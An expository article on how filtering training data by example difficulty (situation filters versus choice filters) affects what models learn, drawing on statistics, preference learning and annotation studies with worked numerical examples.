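# What is lost when training data are filtered by how hard the situation is

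## Filtering by the situation and filtering by the choice

Many machine learning systems learn from records of judgment. Someone names the animal in a photograph, marks the better of two chatbot answers, or grades a solution to a math problem, and developers train a model to reproduce or predict that judgment. Other models and ordinary programs now do much of this judging too. Developers usually clean the records before training, often by removing or downweighting examples that were hard to judge, such as blurred photographs, questions on which people disagreed, and problems that a model almost never solves. Hard examples contain more mistakes, but their correct judgments may be the only evidence in the data of how to act when a situation is confusing or misleading.

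Whether a filter keeps the correct judgments depends on what it takes as input. Each example consists of a situation and a choice. The situation, x, is what the labeler (a person, a model or a program) is given, such as an image, a question or a pair of responses to compare. The choice, y, is what the labeler does in response. A filter gives each example a weight, which is 0 if it drops the example and 1 if it keeps it in full. In a situation filter, the weight w(x) depends only on the situation, so if two people gave opposite answers to the same blurred photograph, the filter keeps both answers or drops both. A choice filter uses a weight w(x, y) that also depends on the answer, so it can drop only the one that looks wrong.

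### A thousand invented labels

Suppose a developer has one label for each of 1,000 situations. Of these situations, 800 are easy, and labelers got 98% of them right. The other 200 are traps, situations with a feature that pulls labelers towards the same wrong answer. Labelers got 70% of the traps right, which makes 140 right labels and 60 wrong ones.

A situation filter that detects traps drops all 200 trap labels. A choice filter needs a checker. If the checker keeps 90% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones, 126 correct and 12 wrong trap labels remain, so 91% of the remaining trap labels are correct.

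| Treatment | Labels kept | Share right | Right trap labels | Wrong trap labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 92.4% | 140 | 60 |
| Drop all traps | 800 | 98.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Check the traps only | 938 | 97.0% | 126 | 12 |
| Check everything | about 847 | 98.2% | 126 | 12 |

A developer who looked only at the share of right labels could barely tell the last three rows apart, because the difference is in the trap columns. Even the checker keeps only 69% of the labels on traps, compared with 89% of those on easy cases, but that leaves some trap labels to learn from.

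These numbers are for a good checker. A checker who is fooled by the same misleading feature might keep 20% of the right trap labels and 90% of the wrong ones. That would leave 28 right labels and 54 wrong ones, which is worse than dropping the traps.

### What selection does to the data

Let P(y | x) stand for how often labelers make choice y in situation x. Among the examples that survive a filter, the frequency becomes

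P(y | x, kept) = w(x, y) P(y | x) / Σ w(x, y′) P(y′ | x),

where the sum runs over all possible choices y′. If the weight depends on x alone, the same number stands above and below the line and cancels. Statisticians call the result covariate shift: the mix of situations changes and the relation between situation and choice stays as it was. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) contrasts it with conditional shift, in which that relation itself changes. Covariate shift has a known repair, which *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) credits to Zadrozny: weight each surviving example by the inverse of its chance of surviving. An example that had one chance in ten of staying then counts ten times as much as one that was certain to stay.

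The cancellation fails where w(x) is zero, because reweighting cannot make up for a situation with no examples left. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) gives the example of a medical dataset that includes only men, which no reweighting can make representative of women.

The same article shows with an example how easily a filter can select on more than x. Software has to estimate a tumor's volume from a CT scan. Discarding noisy scans leaves the relation between scan and volume intact. But suppose patients who received little contrast agent are less likely to enter the data. The dose, which is neither the scan nor the volume, affects how the scan looks. Among scans that look alike, the selection therefore favors some volumes over others, and the software learns a biased relation. In labeling work, a filter on how long the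 labeler took could have the same defect if slow answers to the same question tend to differ from quick ones.

How much a gap in the data matters depends on how well the learner can generalize from the data that remain. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that if the model family contains the true relation, ordinary maximum likelihood on the kept data, without any correction, does as well on the target data as any method can, up to a constant factor. If the family does not contain the true relation, the guarantee no longer holds and reweighting can do better. The paper's error bound also depends on how precisely the kept data determine each parameter (the Fisher information), and removing traps can reduce that precision. Suppose labelers tend to favor long answers, and a filter removes every comparison in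 which the longer answer is worse. The longer answer is then better in every remaining comparison, so a rule that rewards quality and a rule that rewards length fit the data equally well.

Selecting on the choice has a different effect. For a choice between two answers, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, give it exactly. Let a(1) and a(0) be the chances that the filter keeps an example with answer 1 and with answer 0. Then

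log-odds of answer 1 after filtering = log-odds before + log(a(1) / a(0)),

and the identity holds even if the two chances vary from one situation to the next. When they are equal the added term is zero. In the invented traps the odds of a right label were 7 to 3. The checker's rates of 90% and 20% multiply them by 4.5, to 10.5 to 1, which is the 91% found by counting.

A shift like this is welcome if it moves the labels towards the truth, and a developer who knows the rates can reverse it. Fithian and Hastie select on the choice to save computation. A pilot model predicts every label, and their sampler keeps each example with a probability equal to the pilot's error on it. The sampler therefore keeps most surprising labels and drops most predictable ones, the reverse of ordinary cleaning. Since they know every acceptance probability, they can subtract the shift afterwards. If the model is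 correctly specified, the resulting estimate has only twice the variance of a fit to the full data.

A developer who hires a checker seldom knows the rates, and a correction can fail even when the rates are known. In a hypothetical study by Fithian and Hastie, oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else, but the fitted model has no term for that interaction. The model's estimate for the whole population is that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4.0. When the model is fitted to a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people and the standard correction is applied, the estimate is 0.44, which makes oatmeal look protective.

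### Four kinds of difficulty

So far "hard" has meant "trap", but developers use the word for several conditions that have little in common. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, call it a vague and ill-defined term in the literature. They compared 13 methods for finding hard examples and observed that methods that appear to measure the same thing detect different things. Their taxonomy separates wrong labels, which alter P(y | x), from outliers and rare cases, which alter only the mix of situations. They add that rare cases are valid data and that a developer may want more of them.

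For the question of what a filter loses, four kinds need separating.

In a near-boundary case, such as a photograph of an animal that could be a wolf or a dog, the evidence for the two answers is almost balanced. Labelers disagree on such cases, so a single label provides little information. Together, many of these labels locate the boundary between the answers more precisely than examples far from it can.

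A trap may look clear to the person who falls for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions two traps in preference labeling. A labeler may prefer a longer response because it appears more helpful, or reward a confident response that is wrong. More labels do not average out these errors, because the errors lean in the same direction. Correct labels are valuable in these cases because they are the evidence that length or confidence is misleading.

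Some problems, such as a proof in a field the labeler never studied, require knowledge the labeler lacks. The recorded choice is then close to a guess, and dropping it loses little information. An expert could still label the same problem well.

Other problems are too hard for the model to learn from, even when they are labeled correctly. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that training on the hardest preference examples lowered performance. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% did not reduce the drop, which suggests that wrong labels were not the main cause. A larger model might well benefit from the same examples.

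Difficulty is therefore relative to whoever is doing the task. Item response theory, the statistical study of tests, builds this into its formulas. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory's simplest model to crowdsourced labels. In that model, the chance of a right label is σ(ability − difficulty), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A labeler whose ability equals the item's difficulty is right half the time. The difficulty number has meaning only on a scale shared with the abilities of some group of labelers, and groups differ. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared difficulty for language models with several measures of difficulty for people and found mostly weak correlations. Filtering out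 items that people find hard can therefore leave in many that a model finds hard, and vice versa.

### Which scores depend on the recorded choice

In practice, a developer computes a difficulty score for every example and removes those on one side of a threshold. The score's formula determines whether this is a situation filter or a choice filter, whatever the developer calls it.

The most common score is training loss, which for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. If a model gives a photograph a 95% chance of showing a cat and a 5% chance of showing a dog, the loss for that same photograph is 0.05 with the label "cat" and 3.0 with the label "dog". A cut on loss is therefore a choice filter that uses the half-trained model to check the label. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) weights examples in a related way,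 by comparing the model's score for the recorded label with its highest score for any label. An example is easy if the two scores coincide at a high value and hard if the model gives a high score to some other label, so changing the label on an easy example makes it hard.

A high loss can mean that the label is wrong, or that the label is right and the situation is difficult. In *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, Forouzesh and Thiran (2023) measured how hard it is for a filter to separate these cases. They took a dataset of small images in 200 classes, made some classes harder by a controlled amount, and replaced some labels at random. Loss rose with both hardness and label noise. The model's confidence in its own prediction fell with both. That score is not calculated from the recorded label, but the label still affected it because the model had trained on it.

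They then cut the data at the median loss, which discards half of it by design. Where hardness meant closeness to the boundary, the cut removed 82% of the wrong labels and kept 46% of the hardest correct examples. That is not far below the share of all correct labels it kept, which was about 58% by their figures. Where hardness meant belonging to a class with few images, the cut kept about 55% of all correct labels but only 3% of the hardest ones. They also tested a score that combined the model's accuracy on the example during training with the distance between the example's internal representation and the average for its labeled class. In the scarce-class data, this score kept 61% of the hardest correct examples but removed only 46% of the wrong labels, compared with 69% for the median-loss cut.

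Other scores describe the situation. Annotator entropy measures how evenly a group of labelers split over it, from zero when all agree to a maximum when every answer gets the same share. Developers compute it from individual choices, but it is one number for the whole situation, so filtering by it removes the majority's labels along with the minority's. With only two or three labelers, the number is unstable, and one careless answer can cause an item to be removed. Entropy also doesn't distinguish between kinds of difficulty. A 70–30 split has the same entropy whether the 70% are right or wrong, and a misleading item that leads everyone to the same wrong answer has an entropy of zero. Pass rate, the share of a model's sampled answers to a problem that a grader marks correct, also describes the problem, but only for that model at that stage of its training.

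### The case for dropping whole situations

Filtering by the situation is popular despite how much data it can discard, largely because it takes less work. Labelers' disagreements are already recorded, whereas judging the choices themselves means redoing much of the labeling. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for 500 items from a reading task in which annotators decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier annotators had disagreed on every item, so a strict disagreement filter would have removed them all. Four annotators relabeled the items and wrote an explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. Each annotator spent about 26 hours labeling and about 15 more judging.

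After reading the alternatives, the annotators upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 labels with explanations, or 88.6%. They therefore stood by most of their choices in these contested situations, though that does not make the choices correct. Software was a poor substitute for this second round. Scores based on training behavior ranked the errors only a little better than chance, and GPT-4, the best automatic checker in the comparison, did worse than a count of the other annotators' approvals. Current models would presumably narrow that gap.

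A situation filter also has the serious advantage that it needs no judge of the answer, and so cannot favor the judge's opinions. In the same study, agreement among annotators on a standard scale rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they removed the labels they themselves rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only labels that their peers approved. Some of the increase must come from removing mistakes, but some may come from removing dissent, and the two can't be separated using the agreement score. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these data in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and found that approval depended partly on the pairing of labeler and judge, because some people accept each other's reasoning more readily than others do. A developer who checks labels personally risks collecting the labels of people who think like the developer.

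Chew and colleagues also show that the result depends heavily on what counts as an error. When they judged labels against the consensus, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of a wrong label compared with other items, though part of this difference is built in because they identified ambiguity from the annotation patterns themselves. When they counted only labels that the annotators later rejected as their own mistakes, ambiguous items had 0.68 times the odds of error of other items.

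Choice filters can be more or less aggressive. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) compares two that check labels with several trained classifiers. One drops a label only if all the classifiers contradict it, which protects good data but keeps more bad labels. The other drops a label if most of them contradict it, which balances the two mistakes more evenly. The paper warns against discarding correctly labeled exceptions, and the danger is greatest where all the classifiers get the same kinds of examples wrong.

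### Preference pairs and reward models

Chatbot developers collect much of their data on human judgment as preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one the labeler preferred. Here, the situation is the prompt with both responses, and the choice is the labeler's preference. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

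The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the chance that a labeler prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only the difference between the two scores matters; adding ten points to every score changes nothing. When the scores are equal, each response has an even chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scored response about a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) writes as minimizing the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

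The absolute difference between the two responses' reward-model scores is the same whichever response the labeler preferred, so dropping pairs with a small difference, the near-boundary cases, filters by the situation. The loss also depends on which response the labeler preferred, so dropping pairs with a high loss filters by the choice. At a difference of 3, the loss is 0.05 if the labeler preferred the higher-scoring response and 3.05 if the labeler preferred the other, while at a difference of 0 it is 0.69 either way. A filter that drops every pair with a loss above 1 therefore keeps all the near-ties and removes the pairs in which the labeler preferred a response that the reward model scored clearly lower.

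A checker's effect is also easy to calculate, because the score difference is the log-odds of the preference. Suppose 70% of labelers prefer A, which gives a difference of 0.85, and a checker who also prefers A keeps 90% of the votes for it and 20% of the votes against. The difference that the reward model learns grows by log(0.9/0.2), or 1.5, and the model now predicts that 91% of people prefer A. This filtering corrects the data if the dissenters believed a confidently stated falsehood, but if they wanted a shorter answer, it removes most of the evidence of that preference.

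## Learning a person's priorities from uncertain decisions

A person's decisions in clear cases reveal little about their priorities. Nearly every doctor treats a patient who is plainly having a heart attack. Doctors differ over patients who might be having one, because they have to weigh the harm of needless treatment against the harm of missing a heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) formalized this observation in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They used inverse decision theory, an existing framework in which an observer infers from a person's yes-or-no decisions how bad that person considers each kind of mistake.

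### The emergency-room doctor

In the paper's running example, a doctor reads a patient's records and test results, x, and decides whether to treat for a heart attack. Let q(x) be the probability that the patient is having one, given x. The loss is c if the doctor treats a patient who is not having a heart attack, 1 − c if the doctor fails to treat one who is, and 0 if the decision is correct. A single number c between 0 and 1 is enough because only the relative size of the two losses affects which decision is best.

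The expected loss from treating is c(1 − q(x)), and the expected loss from not treating is (1 − c)q(x). Treating is at least as good when q(x) ≥ c, so c is also the doctor's threshold. A doctor who considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as needless treatment has c = 0.1 and treats anyone whose probability of a heart attack is at least 10%.

Each decision puts a bound on c. If the doctor treats a patient at 30%, c is at most 0.3, and if the doctor sends home a patient at 20%, c is above 0.2. Treating a patient at 99% shows only that c is at most 0.99. Two doctors with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3 make the same decision about every patient outside that range.

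Suppose the observer knows q(x) for each patient and wants to find c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Let p_c be the density of patients near the threshold, so that at least a share p_c ε of patients lies within ε above c and at least the same share within ε below it. Laidlaw and Russell's Theorem 4.2 states that any threshold consistent with all the decisions is accurate enough once the number of decisions, m, satisfies

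m ≥ log(2/δ) / (p_c ε).

The proof needs only one patient within ε above the threshold c and one within ε below it. The first must get treatment, so the estimate is at most c + ε. The second must not, so the estimate is above c − ε. The chance that m patients all miss the upper band is at most (1 − p_c ε)^m ≤ e^(−m p_c ε), which is δ/2 at the stated m. The same holds for the lower band, so the chance of missing either band is at most δ.

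If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then p_c = 1. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives log(40)/0.05, or about 74 decisions. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, p_c = 0.1 and the number rises to about 740. Laidlaw and Russell prove that, for the hardest problems that meet the same conditions, every method needs at least log(1/(2δ)) / (8 p_c ε) decisions, which also grows tenfold when p_c falls from 1 to 0.1.

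When every case is clear, no method can reliably estimate a person's threshold (Corollary 4.12). For example, two doctors with thresholds of 0.45 and 0.55 make identical decisions if every patient has a probability of either 0% or 100%. Any method is therefore equally likely to produce a given estimate for either doctor. An estimate of at most 0.5 is wrong by at least 0.05 for the second doctor, and a higher estimate is wrong by at least 0.05 for the first. One of these outcomes must occur at least half the time, so the method is wrong by at least 0.05 at least half the time for one of the doctors, however many decisions it receives.

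### What different filters remove

Suppose a developer drops every patient with q between 0.3 and 0.7 because the diagnosis was too uncertain. This is a situation filter, and all the decisions it keeps are sound. If c lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the doctor treats every remaining patient above that range and none below it, wherever in the range c is. More data filtered this way therefore cannot narrow the estimate of c any further. If c is near 0.3, the doctor considers a missed heart attack about 2.3 times as bad as needless treatment, and if c is near 0.7, the reverse is true. The data therefore do not show which mistake the doctor considers worse.

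The same filter does no harm if c = 0.1, because that doctor's near-boundary cases are the patients near 10%, where the expected costs balance, while the diagnosis is most uncertain at 50%. A filter based on the doctor's hesitation would presumably remove the patients near 10%. So would a filter based on disagreement among doctors with thresholds around 10%, since they disagree only about patients between their thresholds. Such disagreement is evidence of different priorities and can arise without anyone making a mistake.

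Filtering decisions by their outcome also removes good evidence. A doctor with c = 0.1 is right to treat patients who have a 10% to 15% chance of having had a heart attack, but about seven in eight of them did not have one. If a choice filter drops every decision that looks wrong in hindsight, only about one in eight of these treatments remains. If patients are spread evenly across risk levels, the observer then needs roughly eight times as many recorded decisions to estimate c with the same precision.

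These losses would barely affect a test of predictive accuracy. With p_c = 0.1, an estimate of c that is off by 0.05 mispredicts only about 0.5% of the doctor's decisions. Laidlaw and Russell point out that standard learning theory guarantees a low rate of prediction errors, which is weaker than finding c. They add that c matters for predicting decisions in a new setting and for checking a doctor against medical guidelines. It also matters for fairness, because an observer can estimate c separately for patients with and without insurance, and a difference means that the doctor applies different standards. If the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2, the difference affects only patients whose probability is between 10% and 20%.

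### Doctors who ignore some of the evidence

The results so far assume a doctor who makes the best use of all the information. Laidlaw and Russell also consider a doctor under pressure who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows this, they can compute the probability of a heart attack from those two readings alone and use it in place of q(x), and the theorem holds with the same formula. A patient whose heart tracing (ECG) makes the diagnosis clear may still be an uncertain case for this doctor, so a difficulty score calculated from the full record can pick out the wrong patients.

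Learning the doctor's priorities is harder if the observer does not know which readings the doctor uses. The number of decisions needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error ε takes about four times the data. Laidlaw and Russell prove that some problems require this many. The number of readings available matters less, because if the doctor uses s of n readings, the number of decisions needed grows roughly in proportion to s log n.

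These guarantees also require, roughly, that different ways of ignoring evidence lead to noticeably different decisions. In an example from Laidlaw and Russell where this condition fails, one doctor looks only at a first measurement and has c = 0.4, while another looks only at a second and has c = 0.6. Each doctor treats when the measurement they look at is positive. In the data, the two measurements are always both positive or both negative, so the doctors make the same decisions and no observer can tell which doctor made them. The doctors would make different decisions for a patient with conflicting measurements, so a developer who dropped such patients as confusing could create this problem in data that did not have it.

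Assuming only that the doctor is close to optimal is not enough either. A threshold that is slightly wrong for the doctor's priorities is still nearly optimal if few patients are near it, so the same decisions are nearly optimal for a range of values of c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that even unlimited data may not identify c under this assumption alone.

Two other assumptions limit how well the results apply to real records. The first is that the observer and the doctor both know the distribution of cases, including the probability of a heart attack for each set of test results. A doctor with c = 0.2 who doubles every risk starts treating patients at a true risk of 10%, and so appears to have c = 0.1. *Revealed Information* (2024) addresses this problem with the example of a judge who sets bail, and characterizes which combinations of priorities and prior beliefs could explain the observed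 decisions. The second assumption is that people minimize expected loss, but psychologists have documented systematic departures from this rule.

### Why easy questions can teach more

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It studies robots that learn a person's priorities by showing two or more possible movements and asking which is best. In the opening example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 meters per second seems equally likely to be the person's ideal. An established method, volume removal, selects the question whose answer should rule out the most possibilities. It might ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 meters per second. That question splits the range in half, but nobody can answer it reliably. The paper proves that showing the same movement twice also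 achieves the best possible score under this method.

They choose questions by information gain instead. If ω stands for the person's priorities and Q for the question, then

information gain = H(answer | Q) − E_ω[H(answer | Q, ω)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over all the priorities that the robot considers possible. A good question is therefore one whose answer the robot cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. If every person would answer at random, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half of the possible priorities lead to one certain answer and half to the other, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, is the most that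 a single comparison can provide.

To work out the plate example, we can assume that a speed loses one point of reward for every meter per second it differs from the ideal, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Someone whose ideal is 3 then picks 4.9 over 5.1 only 55% of the time but picks 2 over 8 about 98% of the time. Both questions test whether the ideal is above or below 5, but averaged over the whole range of ideal speeds, the first gives about 0.007 bits of information and the second about 0.76.

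Bıyık and colleagues compared the information-gain method with one that tends to show people nearly identical options. They tested both with 15 participants in simulations of driving and of a robot tossing an object into baskets, and with 12 participants on a real robot arm. For each task, people answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, they also reported fewer indistinguishable options (p < 0.05 and p < 0.005, respectively) and preferred the behavior that the robot learned from the information-gain questions (p < 0.05). These results are evidence against asking people to choose between nearly identical options, but they don't show that a robot can do without every hard question.

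In an appendix, Laidlaw and Russell argue that the two sets of findings are compatible, because there is a tradeoff between making decisions easy for a person and making the person's priorities identifiable to an observer. Decisions near the person's boundary are probably the hardest to make, but an observer who never sees them cannot determine the priorities exactly.

In the plate example, once the robot knows that the ideal speed is between 4.5 and 5.5, the choice between 2 and 8 is no longer easy, since even a person at the edge of that range picks the better option only 73% of the time. The same question now yields about 0.06 bits. Easy questions narrow the range quickly at first, but further precision has to come from hard ones, which take many answers because each answer is unreliable. The theorem for the emergency-room doctor leaves out this need for many answers because it assumes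 that the doctor decides perfectly even when q(x) is barely above c.

Researchers can sometimes make a hard question easier instead of dropping it. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot identified which considerations a person's earlier teaching had left unclear, such as how far a coffee mug should stay from people. The robot then asked about those considerations and told the person to focus on them. In a study with 12 participants, both targeting the questions and telling people what to focus on significantly improved what the robot had learned after ten questions. Telling people what to focus on also made the questions easier to answer.

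However, in simulations where one consideration was unclear, learning with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that consideration against the others. That balance corresponds to the doctor's c. One participant was unsure how much to prioritize the named consideration over the rest.

Merker and colleagues showed the movements in simulation because a physical robot would have needed a safety filter. People would then have seen only acceptable behavior, and reward models calibrated on such data give too much reward to behavior that people reject.

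### Learning from mistakes

The impossibility result for clear cases depends on the doctor never making a mistake. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, in which people make mistakes at random but make costly ones less often. For the doctor, this gives

log-odds of treating = β(q(x) − c),

where β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the decisions are random, and as β grows they approach perfection. Take β = 5 and c = 0.2. The doctor then fails to treat 1.8% of patients who are certainly having a heart attack and treats 27% of those who certainly are not. The corresponding log-odds of deciding correctly are 4 and 1, which is exactly the ratio of the two costs. Clear cases now reveal c, and so could the data with a gap between 0.3 and 0.7.

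This inference relies entirely on the assumed pattern of mistakes. If the doctor missed those heart attacks because of interruptions, the error rates would not reflect the doctor's priorities. Laidlaw and Russell find such random errors implausible when the heart attack is obvious. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) obtains general guarantees under Boltzmann rationality, on the grounds that a full account of someone's preferences requires some sign of how they rank the inferior options. It also notes that perfectly Boltzmann behavior would require people to estimate the value of every action perfectly.

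People's mistakes can reveal more about their goals than good decisions do. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, and measured how well an observer could infer their goals. In small random environments, given enough data, every type of bias except one modeled on loss aversion had at least one setting that made inference better than it was for a perfectly rational person.

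Their driving example shows why. A driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars no matter how much they care about speed. A short-sighted driver leaves the road to overtake if they care enough about speed, and otherwise merges normally. With a planning horizon of three steps, the driver's behavior provided about half the information needed to identify their priorities among four possibilities, compared with 0.3% for a horizon of seven steps. As with the doctor, behavior is informative only when people with different priorities act differently, and a bias can create more situations where they do.

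The observer has to know about the bias. When Chan and colleagues treated systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational, the inferred goals could be worse than the observer's initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, often worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Learning more from a biased person than from a rational one required a precise model of the bias. All of these people were simulated. A developer who does not know which biases influenced a set of examples may have good reason to distrust them.

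### How much to trust each choice

For a comparison between two options, the rationality coefficient multiplies the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))).

The usual Bradley–Terry model sets β to 1 for everyone. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, examined what happens when this value is wrong. They estimated β by giving people a known goal, collecting their choices, and finding the β that made those choices most probable. In simulations with very noisy feedback, using the estimated β led to much better inference than using 1.

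Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. If someone mistakenly picks an option that is worse by 2 points, the probability of that choice under the true rewards is 27% when the learner assumes β = 0.5, 12% at β = 1, and 0.25% at β = 3. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this probability falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a single mistake counts more strongly against the true rewards. Underestimating β is safer because, if the person makes no mistakes, the true rewards remain among the best explanations of the data at any β, although the learner becomes confident more slowly. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found it better to underestimate β slightly, and with little data, a value below the true one gave the best results.

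Fitting a single coefficient, β, can compensate for some systematic biases. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, it helped with people who were short-sighted or attended only to the most intense moments of an experience, but not with optimists. They also ran a study in which seven people gave both comparisons and demonstrations, using deliberately slippery controls for the demonstrations. Fitting β improved learning from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The sample was small, and calibrating β this way requires people to adopt a known goal, which can be difficult to arrange outside an experiment.

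A developer can also vary β from one example to the next. Lowering β for hard situations, whatever the person chose, is a gentler form of situation filter, and setting it to zero is the same as dropping the example. This limits the harm from random errors but cannot correct a trap in which most people choose the wrong answer. If three of every four recorded choices favor the wrong answer and all four get the same β, the wrong answer receives the higher reward. To reverse this, the choice that favors the right answer needs a β more than three times that of each choice that favors the wrong one, so β has to depend on what the person chose.

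Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, used this approach to train language models on questions that tend to trigger cognitive biases. A second language model judged how biased each preferred answer appeared, and the training program lowered β accordingly. Horter and colleagues object to adjusting β by the situation alone because this also discounts the people who avoided the bias. On the larger of their two datasets, with simulated preferences that favored the biased answer three to one, the trained model answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with about 1.8% when β was fixed at 1 and 42.4% before this training. The method depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. Where the judge was right less than 55% of the time about a type of bias, the trained model's accuracy on that type improved by at most one percentage point.

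## Hard-to-annotate words and the cost of noisy labels

The theorem about the emergency-room doctor supports keeping hard cases because it assumes someone who applies a single threshold without error. Annotators are less reliable, and in an early experiment with their labels, dropping hard cases worked slightly better.

### Twenty annotators and ten texts

*Difficult Cases* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2014) uses annotations of ten texts. At the first appearance of each word, annotators pointed out any earlier words related to it by meaning or association. Words with at least one such link counted as semantically old, and the rest as new. The researchers excluded two of the 22 student annotators as outliers. Agreement among the other 20 was κ = 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some words were hard to judge, and annotators also had lapses of attention because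 they had to keep all of the preceding text in mind.

The researchers sorted the words by the number of annotators who called them old.

| Votes for "old" | Group | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Easy, new | 938 | 40% |
| 3–8 | Hard, new | 571 | 25% |
| 9–11 | Very hard | 190 | 8% |
| 12–16 | Hard, old | 302 | 13% |
| 17–20 | Easy, old | 325 | 14% |

They then ran the same experiment 25 times. Each time, they set aside a random 20% of the words for testing and trained a linear support vector machine on different parts of the rest. This classifier separates two classes with a straight line. Its two features measured how closely a word was related to its best match earlier in the text. One came from latent semantic analysis (LSA), which compares how words are distributed across *Wall Street Journal* articles. The other came from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that links words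 by meaning. They labeled the very hard words by coin flip.

| Training data | Accuracy on easy words | Accuracy on hard words |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.781 | 0.643 |
| Easy and a sample of 100 hard | 0.779 | 0.645 |
| Easy and hard | 0.764 | 0.654 |
| Easy, hard and very hard | 0.761 | 0.650 |
| Hard only | 0.620 | 0.626 |

Adding the hard words to the training data lowered accuracy on easy words by 1.7 percentage points, or about four words in a test set of roughly 250, and raised accuracy on hard words by 1.1 points. Both differences were statistically significant across the 25 runs, but the runs reshuffled the same words, so the significance test overstates how certain the differences are. When easy and hard words are weighted by their shares in the texts, overall accuracy is 71.8% without the hard words in training and 71.4% with them.

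The model trained only on hard words called every word new in 24 of the 25 runs, so its scores reflect little more than how common new words were in the tests. (The counts above would give such a model about 0.74 on easy words. The precision and recall that the paper reports imply that about 62% of the test words were new, which fits the 0.620, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.) Beigman Klebanov and Beigman conclude that easy cases are more informative about hard cases than the hard cases themselves. But the easy-only model beat the hard-only model on hard words by less than two points, even though the hard-only model had learned almost nothing. Training on both gave the best result on hard words.

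The failure also doesn't prove that the hard labels contained no information. A support vector machine is trained to predict the more likely label. If that label is "new" nearly everywhere among the hard words, labeling every word "new" is close to the best it can do, even if the share of old words rises steadily with the features.

### Hard case bias

The loss of accuracy on easy words is an example of hard case bias, the share of easy test cases that a model gets wrong because of hard cases in its training data. The term comes from an earlier theoretical paper by the same two researchers, *Learning with Annotation Noise* (Beigman and Beigman Klebanov, 2009). The paper assumes that all annotators agree on easy cases, and that each annotator flips a coin, which may be biased, on a hard case.

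The first result concerns a learner that picks the boundary with the fewest training errors. In the worst case, all the hard cases lie in a band on one side of the true boundary, with a few easy cases between the band and the boundary. If enough of the coin flips in the band happen to give the wrong label, the learner can reduce its training errors by moving the boundary past the band, but it then misclassifies those easy cases.

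Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 cases (15%) are hard, and their labels are fair coin flips. The difference between the numbers of heads and tails has a standard deviation of √1,500, or about 39, so an imbalance of 77 is within the usual 95% range. To fit that imbalance, the learner could make up to 77 errors on the 8,500 easy cases, or 0.9%. With a million cases, the figure falls to 0.09%. The worst-case bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of cases, so a large dataset mostly removes it.

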